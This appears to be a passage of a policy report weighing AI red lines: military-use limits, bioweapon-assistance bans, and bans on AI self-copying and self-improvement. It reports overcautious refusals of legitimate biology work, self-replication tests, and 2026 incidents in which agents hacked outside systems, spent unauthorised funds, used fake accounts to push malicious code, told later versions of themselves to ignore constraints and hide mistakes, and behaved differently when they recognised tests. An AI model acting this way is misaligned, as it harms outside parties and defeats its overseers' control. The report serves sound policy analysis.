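Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A few days before the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal on the day the government broke with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids would still let an agency analyse data it can lawfully buy.

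If a rival's model is just as good as Claude, Anthropic's limits don't protect anyone from military surveillance or autonomous weapons; they only keep Anthropic from taking part. If Claude is better, the limits may delay the work or make it less effective. For surveillance, some people then keep their privacy for longer. For weapons, the effect is less clear, because an army that goes ahead with a less reliable model may kill more people by mistake.

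Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect by making the issue public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and both companies might find it harder to ignore their staff in future negotiations. If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have a harder choice, although it could still adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. It could also agree to the limits and secretly break them, because a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has no way to know.

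A law or treaty that bound the Pentagon would solve most of these problems for the companies. None of them could lose the work to a less scrupulous rival, and the government would have no supplier to punish for setting limits. The companies would forgo little revenue, but the burden would fall on the armed forces and security agencies of the governments that had to agree to it. The US government gave up a model it valued rather than accept two narrow limits from a supplier, and Russia would not even agree to negotiate.

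## Banning AI help with biological weapons

No government defends using AI to make biological weapons, and no company could lawfully sell help with them, so a ban should meet little resistance. It would mainly burden biologists, whose ordinary questions can resemble an attacker's, and developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what people do with a model after releasing it.

### What states and companies already forbid

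The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, or to help anyone else obtain them. Members must also prevent such work on their own territory. The Convention binds 189 states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). It forbids the weapons however people make them, so it already covers weapons made with the help of AI. A new ban would mostly add duties for AI developers.

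The leading developers have voluntarily taken on many of these duties. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections aimed narrowly at certain tasks in developing biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also filters hazardous biology requests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in that family, including the cheapest, in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. A ban that matched these companies' own policies would not reduce their sales, and it would make less careful competitors take on the same expense.

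Even so, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on the subject as disconnected from reality. Countries have long failed to agree on how to check compliance with the Convention, which gives this view some support.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the Convention's members to use the political opening and spend less time analysing the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical. The United States had opposed formal verification for more than two decades, and the speech gave little detail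 on how the new system would work.

The proposal has not given the Convention a way to check compliance. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres warned a working group in Geneva that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The group was still discussing how to strengthen the Convention.

AI could help check compliance by comparing what a state declares about its laboratories with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and pointing out where they don't match. But a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment, so inspectors would still have to go inside. Software that reads a laboratory's records would also expose the secrets that the United States wanted to protect when it rejected inspections in 2001, and states would have to trust whoever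 built and ran the system.

### What the safeguards cost

Developers enforce their own bans partly with classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. However, it required 23.7 per cent more computation and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. The next version required only about 1 per cent more computation and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real use.

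For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on running its models, this would reduce the added cost from about $1.2 billion to $50 million. The saving is possible because a cheap check of the model's internal computations now screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a more expensive classifier.

An average over all users says little about biologists, because most people never ask about biology. Suppose biologists send one request in 200, and all the wrongly refused requests are theirs. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent overall would then mean that biologists lose one harmless request in ten. Tests on scientific material have found rates much higher than the average:

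| Source | What was tested | Share refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A month of harmless requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | General chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Expert chemistry questions | 26% |
| *BioFirewall* | Harmless biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% |
| *BioFirewall* | Harmless biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% |
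| *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Biology and cybersecurity questions, Claude Fable 5 | Nearly 100% |

The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that errors become more common as questions become more specialised. The chemistry figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first classifiers. It also found that larger classifiers made fewer such errors.

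*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models responded when asked to screen biological sequences for danger. Sonnet 5 refused to screen 83 per cent of the toxins and Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8. Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any sequences. How much safeguards burden scientists therefore depends a lot on how well the developer builds them, though refusing to screen a toxin is different from refusing to help someone make one.

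Claude Fable 5 was an extreme case. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched it with a very broad biology filter because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the release. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It also refused about 35 per cent of the long computer tasks in a separate test. When it refused, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead, so users often got a weaker answer rather than none.

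In August 2026 Anthropic updated the filter, which cut switches to an older model by about 85 per cent for biology, according to IntuitionLabs. The next version, Fable 5.1, still switched to an older model for requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm, including some in virology. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists is by invitation only, which probably favours researchers at well-known institutions over students and small laboratories.

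*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in September in which several models were given a question about preparing patients' samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four leading open-weight models. A molecular biologist scored two of the open-weight models' answers at 85 per cent and Opus 5's at 75 per cent. One question and one grader are too few to show much about which model is best, but the test does show that a scientist can get round an overcautious filter by changing supplier, and an attacker could try the same thing.

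Safeguards now add little to a large developer's computing costs. They burden some biologists much more, and the published refusal rates don't measure how much research the safeguards delay or how many customers they drive away.

### Why the valuable skill is also the dangerous one

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if biology were a minor use of AI, but they are competing to sell models for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes one for planning experiments and drug discovery.

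OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to five different targets. Many medicines work by binding to a particular molecule in the body, so a model that designs such proteins could be worth a lot to a drug company. Many toxins also act by binding to molecules in the body. The results show that a skill relevant to both medicines and toxins now comes with a model that people also use for email and accounts. They do not show that GPT-6 can design a weapon, which would take much more than a protein that binds.

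Companies that test AI models for misuse treat skill at protein design as a warning sign. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, includes a dual-use protein-design task in its assessments. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model, with OpenAI's filters switched off, beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests and did very well at designing proteins, results that would also appeal to a drug company.

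A ban on AI help with biological weapons would still let developers sell AI help with biology, if they could tell customers doing legitimate work from those seeking weapons.

### Telling a scientist from an attacker

The Convention separates weapons from legitimate research mainly by purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but not to attack people. An inspector can judge what the microbe is for from the laboratory's staff, equipment and records, whereas an AI developer usually sees only what the user types.

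The World Economic Forum council concedes that whether an answer helps also depends on who asks. An explanation that teaches an experienced virologist nothing may give a beginner the one step they were missing. A detailed answer may save an expert months of work but be useless to a beginner who can't follow it. A law against "substantial help" would therefore forbid giving an answer to one person and allow giving the same answer to another.

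Knowing more about users doesn't always show whether they intend harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological misuse in which users got around controls that block Claude in certain regions and hid the purpose of their research. According to KEYT, the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. It closed the accounts of people it found misusing its models. But it called the people in the five cases "working scientists" and said it did not claim they intended harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. It withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

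A scientist who hides the purpose of a request may be planning to cause harm, or may just be tired of refusals. If a company can't tell which, despite being able to read the conversations and investigate the accounts, a treaty body would have even more trouble.

Developers cannot tell what a user intends, so they decide what to forbid mostly by subject. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with and uses them to train its classifiers. In its public example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. For dual-use subjects, which are neither clearly harmless nor clearly forbidden, the company may give users a weaker model or ask them to prove who they are, so that it can decide whether to trust them.

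The method is practical, but its boundaries need constant adjustment. Anthropic made its biology filter very broad when it launched Fable 5 and narrowed it again in August, and a treaty could not change its definitions that quickly. A list of forbidden subjects can also leave gaps if it is drawn up with only human epidemics in mind. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, points out that biological threats extend to agriculture and military equipment. Both problems are reasons to leave the detailed rules to a technical body, as Segerie suggests.

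### Whether AI helps beginners

How much a ban would prevent depends on how much AI helps. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, although answering written questions is very different from working in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test the difference AI makes. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together resembled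 the production of a virus, using harmless materials.

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

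So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out some difficult parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

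In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models had often given wrong advice about a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. In that task, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group produced a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people got past the planning step and then mostly failed at the lab work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

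AI already helped beginners a great deal in 2025 with biology work that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better on their own, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and the tests did not involve handling materials.

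Together, the trials suggest that in 2025 AI was much better at giving beginners knowledge than at making them competent in a laboratory. The reanalysis is a good reason to expect more from current models, but how much more is uncertain. Neither trial measured how much AI helps experienced biologists, who can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills. A ban might matter more for them than for beginners.

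### Why open-weight models are the hard case

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), because people can then run their own copies in private. Retraining a copy so that it no longer refuses requests takes little money or skill.

Someone prepared to commit mass murder is unlikely to obey a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and nobody would see them break it. A behaviour ban that required developers to train every model to refuse would not be much better, because the user could undo the training. An effective rule has to apply before the model is published, either to what it learns or to whether the developer may release it.

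A rule on training data could require developers to leave out the most dangerous biological texts. An attacker would then have to teach the model this material, whereas a model trained only to refuse still knows it. The protection is incomplete because an attacker could find the missing papers and ask the model to explain them. OpenAI's protein results suggest that removing some biology texts may not remove the ability to design proteins, if a general-purpose model can do so by reasoning and writing code. Filtering could also leave vaccine researchers with a worse model. To check compliance, inspectors would need to see training data that developers guard closely.

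A rule on release would forbid developers to publish the weights of models that give too much help with biological weapons. It would need a threshold for how much help is too much and a way to test whether a model exceeds it. Breaches would be easy to see, since a developer can hardly publish a model secretly. But governments could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and the rule would not affect models that are already public.

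Such a rule would be a capability cap on open-weight models, and it would cost far more than a use ban because everyone who wanted the model for ordinary work would lose the chance to download and adapt it. In the bede.im test, a DeepSeek model gave one of the two best answers for 5 cents, while Opus 5 cost $2.15. Kimi K3 gave the other best answer, and both models' developers are Chinese. A release rule would therefore put much of its burden on Chinese companies, while American companies that keep their weights private might gain customers. China could reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to help its competitors.

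### What the ban would prevent

Biological attacks are very rare even though many people have the relevant training, so most people who could attempt one evidently don't want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

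This is less reassuring if AI greatly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack. Ten times as many capable people would mean roughly ten times as many attempts, unless the newcomers were less inclined to violence than the existing experts. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate risk from models' test results by combining past attacks, expert judgement and forecasts. It acknowledges that experts disagree about how serious the threat is, especially from people acting alone.

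Without a rule on training data or release, a ban would mainly stop people who rely on the best models that companies run themselves. It would make careless companies adopt safeguards that the leading ones already have, and keep companies from dropping those safeguards to win customers. That could stop an impulsive attacker with little technical skill, and delay a better-prepared one while open-weight models remained less useful for the task. The ban would do little against a state with a secret weapons programme, which could use an open-weight model or train its own.

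With such a rule, the ban could also keep the most dangerous new abilities out of models that anyone can download. This would work only if both the United States and China enforced it, because a single developer outside the agreement could supply attackers everywhere. Even without the rule, the ban is worth having because it costs developers little, provided that they keep reducing wrongful refusals. Adding the rule would prevent considerably more harm, but governments would have to restrict models with many lawful uses, a sacrifice that narrow bans are supposed to avoid.

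## Banning AI systems that copy or improve themselves without permission

An AI system that copied itself to new computers without permission would be hard to shut down, because its operators would have to find every copy. A system that improved itself could become more capable faster than people could check whether it was still safe. Campaigners usually put both into a single red line, but banning self-improvement would cost far more than banning self-copying, because no customer pays for unauthorised copies, while AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

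### From Beijing to the Global Call

The red line dates back to a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

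IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines. The first was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that could train its own successor unaided would break it. The other four cover power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that do serious damage, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

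The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite this consensus as the basis for their own version, which would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Their rule is looser than the Beijing version because it allows minor improvements without permission and doesn't require a person to take part in the copying or improvement.

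Senior staff at the leading AI companies signed the Global Call, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Since the organisers do not endorse any particular red line, these signatures don't show that either man would accept this one.

Both versions are capability caps. The World Economic Forum council instead suggests a behaviour ban that would forbid AI systems from copying themselves autonomously. Its list of possible red lines does not mention self-improvement.

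### Why self-improvement is the expensive half

AI companies run many copies of the same model at once, and an agent working on a large task may start several helpers that use the same model. People have authorised this copying, so a ban on unauthorised copying would not take any product off sale. To comply, a company would mainly have to keep its model's weights from leaving its servers, which it already tries to do because the weights are valuable.

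Self-improvement is much harder to separate from ordinary business. AI companies use models to write code, help design hardware, test other models and produce feedback for training them. Participants at The Future Society's London meeting in December 2025 noted that AI systems were already helping to train and improve other AI systems, so any threshold would be contentious. A rule strict enough to slow this work would leave a developer's current sales intact but delay its next model, and that delay could decide which company leads the market in two years.

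Some participants suggested an outright ban on systems that update their own weights while in use. Such a ban would be fairly clear, because engineers know whether a model's weights change after release. But it would miss much of what people worry about, since a model with fixed weights can still write the software that trains its successor.

### What human authorisation would still permit

A research director could approve a six-month programme of automated research on its first day, and every later improvement by the agents would arguably have explicit human authorisation. The rule could instead require a person to approve each change. But if agents proposed 400 changes a day, one engineer reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each. Few people could understand a change to a training program in that time, and an engineer who refused too many would slow the company's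 work.

The London participants expected governments and companies to exploit this by citing national security and claiming that superficial oversight was enough, on the grounds that beating China mattered more. They also thought any universal rule on self-improvement would first require the United States and China to coordinate.

A stronger rule might require reviewers to understand each important change, have time to test it and be free to refuse it. That would slow research to about the speed of human review, which is probably what the Beijing signatories wanted. It would also be very expensive, so the ban on unapproved self-improvement can be cheap only if approval is mostly a formality.

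The ban on self-copying has a different loophole. If any human's permission counts, a criminal can authorise an AI system to spread across other people's computers. The drafters would need to specify whose permission counts. They could require it from both the model's developer and the owner of the computer that receives the copy, although this would be awkward for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone copy them.

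### Whether models can already copy themselves

Researchers disagree about whether AI models can copy themselves, partly because they test different things. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported asking two open-weight models to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90 per cent. In the follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), 11 of 32 systems succeeded. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. The researchers concluded that existing systems had crossed the red line.

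The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious, because it asked whether a model could survive on its own in the outside world. For AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, researchers identified four things a model would have to do:

- obtain its own weights;
- acquire money or computing power;
- install itself on new machines;
- keep running there without people regaining control.

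They then wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these steps. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. Every model failed the kind of identity check that banks use.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because they struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. It also found no evidence yet that models were trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

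The *SOCK* benchmark (2025) produced similar results. Eight models tried five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts, but none got beyond the second level on the benchmark's scales of replication ability.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade went further by telling models to break into a series of deliberately vulnerable computers and install a working AI model on them. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's within a year.

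Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* explains that the Anthropic and OpenAI models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, not their own, which their developers keep private. Two Qwen models also copied Qwen weights, and the better of them succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts.

Outside experts told Live Science that criminals using such agents were a more immediate worry than models spreading by themselves. They also doubted that a very large model could move unnoticed. The file in Palisade's test was about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size should stand out on a monitored network.

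The Fudan results suggest that several open-weight models could already copy themselves in early 2025, which would have breached a ban on any system with that ability. The tests revealed no breach of a narrower ban on unauthorised copying, because the researchers had told the models to replicate. Most of the models tested are well behind current ones, so the ability is probably more common now.

### Asking developers for proof

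Unauthorised copying is easy to define compared with other proposed red lines, because it involves actions that investigators can identify. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the post on the OECD's website, contrasts it with power seeking. An AI system might gather more computing power or information just to do its user's task, and nobody has a precise test for when this becomes excessive.

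Even with a clear definition, there is still the question of how anyone would know in advance that a model would obey. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors on the World Economic Forum council want developers to provide "high-confidence guarantees of compliance". Before release, a developer might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated purpose. The council's gold standard is formal proof, which shows mathematically that software always behaves as specified. The council accepts that other methods are possible, and it wants built-in safeguards in case the safety case is wrong.

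The Beijing signatories also put the burden on developers to show that their systems comply, which they could do through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. IDAIS's later statement from Venice, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, added that developers should show this to the authorities in their own countries.

Most current AI products run on large language models, which learn mainly by imitating vast amounts of human writing. The OECD-hosted post argues that developers probably cannot prove that these models will stay within a red line, for two reasons. First, nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough to make confident, quantitative statements about what they will do. Second, anyone who did would probably find that the models will cross the line, because imitating people can include imitating their wish to survive.

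Testing alone cannot rule out unauthorised copying. Suppose a developer gives a model 30,000 varied tasks and it never copies itself. As a rule of thumb, the developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 100 unauthorised copies a day. To be equally confident of fewer than one a year, the developer would need more than a billion tests without a failure. These estimates also assume that customers behave like the testers, but some customers will look for requests that make the model misbehave.

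### How the burden of proof changes the cost

Suppose a government bans AI models from copying themselves without permission and lets companies sell only models they can prove will never do this. If the OECD-hosted post is right, no company can prove this about a large language model, so the government would have to keep all such models off the market, including any that have never copied themselves. Developers would lose all their revenue from these models, even though no customer pays for the banned behaviour.

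If the government drops the requirement for proof, companies can keep selling their models, and the ban costs them little. But regulators can then act only after a model has copied itself. A fine might make the developer more careful next time, but it would not shut down a copy running on computers that nobody has identified.

The economic argument for narrow bans therefore works only for the weaker version of this ban. Some supporters of the ban would not mind, because they see the expense as part of its purpose. The OECD-hosted post recommends that developers who cannot make the case start again and invest in new designs whose safety they can verify. The World Economic Forum council, which wants red lines to be demanding, says companies should have to take measures such as system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing.

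A regulator could ask for strong evidence, rather than proof, that a model cannot replicate itself. AISI designed RepliBench partly to provide such evidence. If a model cannot perform one of the steps that replication requires, it probably cannot replicate, and its developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. This argument weakens as models improve, and with scores above 60 per cent in 2025, it may not hold much longer for the best models.

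A developer could then rely on containment, making it physically difficult for the weights to leave. If a company let no more than 10 gigabytes of unexplained data out of a data centre each day, copying out a 1,000-gigabyte model would take at least 100 days. An inspector could check this limit without predicting what the model might do. But the London participants warned that a capable model might find a flaw in the system that hosts it or persuade a person to help.

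Containment also has no value for open-weight models, because their weights are already public. An agent might copy only the program that directs it, and the copy could keep using the model on the company's servers. If the company detected the copy, it could cut off that access.

### The objection from ordinary software

Critics of the proof requirement can point out that no complex software meets it. Companies release operating systems and web browsers with serious flaws and repair them later, and governments allow this. Formal proof has worked best for programs whose correct behaviour engineers can specify exactly. Nobody has exactly specified what it means for a general-purpose agent to refrain from copying itself in every situation it might meet. Setting a standard that no existing product can meet in effect bans the product.

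Supporters reply that nuclear regulators already work this way. An operator must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor, and the regulator does not relax this requirement because the operator does not know how to build a plant that safe. The OECD-hosted post argues that the necessary level of safety depends on what people need protection from, not on what developers can currently do.

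The comparison with nuclear power is persuasive in principle. If an escaped AI system could do as much harm as a reactor accident, then developers not knowing how to prevent an escape is a reason to wait. The comparison is less useful as a practical guide, because nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from well-understood physics and the failure rates of pumps and valves, while AI developers have no equivalent method for a language model. Aviation may be a better comparison. Its regulators approve complicated flight software on the basis of disciplined development, extensive testing and backup systems, which is closer to requiring strong evidence than proof that the software is free of errors. Regulation is not cheap in either industry, however.

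### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents repeatedly did things in 2026 that their developers did not want. In July, agents from OpenAI escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Globaia reports that two researchers from the testing organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' unedited transcripts. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is one expert's impression, but few people had seen as much of the evidence.

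OpenAI began publishing such cases in September, starting with six. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model in training wrote notes telling its later self to disregard its usual constraints and not to be subservient to humans. It did this 27 times. An earlier model left notes about hiding its mistakes from the people overseeing it.

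*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the total had reached 19 by mid-October. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it did not have permission to use. In its written reasoning, each model questioned whether the action was ethical before going ahead.

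Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

AISI had a similar experience in July with models from both companies. Lü Qian (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its human maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) found the incident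 had caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' safety filters, so the public versions of these models would have been under tighter control.

### Which of these incidents a ban would have covered

None of these accounts describes a model copying its own weights to a new computer, and a ban on self-copying would have covered none of them. Other behaviour bans that scientists have proposed would have covered several:

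| Incident | Ban on self-copying or self-improvement | Other proposed behaviour bans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face | No | Yes: breaking into computer systems |
| Claude models broke into outside systems during tests | No | Yes: breaking into computer systems |
| An OpenAI model took hospital data from a site that had refused it access | No | Yes: breaking into computer systems |
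| An OpenAI model spent a stranger's cryptocurrency | No | Possibly: power seeking |
| Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code | No | Yes: impersonating a human |
| An OpenAI model told its later self to ignore its constraints | Only if "improve" covers written notes | Unclear |
| An OpenAI model told its later self to hide mistakes | Only if "improve" covers written notes | Deception, if the mistakes concerned a red line |

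The notes come closest to self-improvement, because the model used them to try to change how it would behave later. They didn't alter its weights, so a rule about weights would not cover them. A rule against an AI system leaving any instructions for itself would, but it would also forbid products customers pay for, such as assistants that remember their preferences and agents that keep a to-do list during a long job.

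The World Economic Forum council's list would forbid any unauthorised access by an AI system, while the Beijing scientists would forbid only cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Their version would not have covered AISI's incident, which caused no such harm. The council's version would be better for negotiators who want a ban to give early warning.

### What a ban adds when developers already object

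Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted its models to hack other organisations, but a ban might still have made them more careful. After the incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. It had also relied on automated graders that sometimes marked the bad behaviour in the hospital data case as correct. Yoshua Bengio thinks such graders may have rewarded cheating in earlier training and so made the Hugging Face attack more likely. A large penalty for a break-in would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to take these precautions before July.

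The incidents were expensive even without a ban. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that it was "a good time to slow down". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its work only at the end of September. A developer that has to stop training for two weeks may lose more than it would have spent on isolating its tests properly, so companies already have some commercial reason to prevent such incidents.

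Regulators would also have to find out about breaches. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents took place in May or June, but Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary. Outsiders exposed one incident, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board, before the company announced it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

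If governments fined companies for every breach they admitted to, companies would have less reason to look for breaches or report them. Aviation authorities deal with this by giving some protection to people who promptly report their own mistakes. An AI ban would probably need a similar arrangement, with a legal duty to report and much heavier penalties for concealing a breach than for the breach itself.

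The aftermath of the AISI incident also shows how hard it would be for a developer to prove that it had fixed the problem. Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them in similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. If models can recognise tests, they could pass every one before release and still misbehave afterwards.

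In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. A regulator that followed this advice could block a model for copying itself in a test, but could not conclude from good behaviour in the same test that the model was safe to release.

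## Capping the computation used to train AI

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers can count these operations, whereas nobody can yet prove how a model will behave, and bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A low enough cap could prevent some dangerous systems from being built, but it would also take away one of the main ways AI companies improve their products. The economic cost depends heavily on where governments set the limit, and the main proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

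### The draft agreement of November 2025

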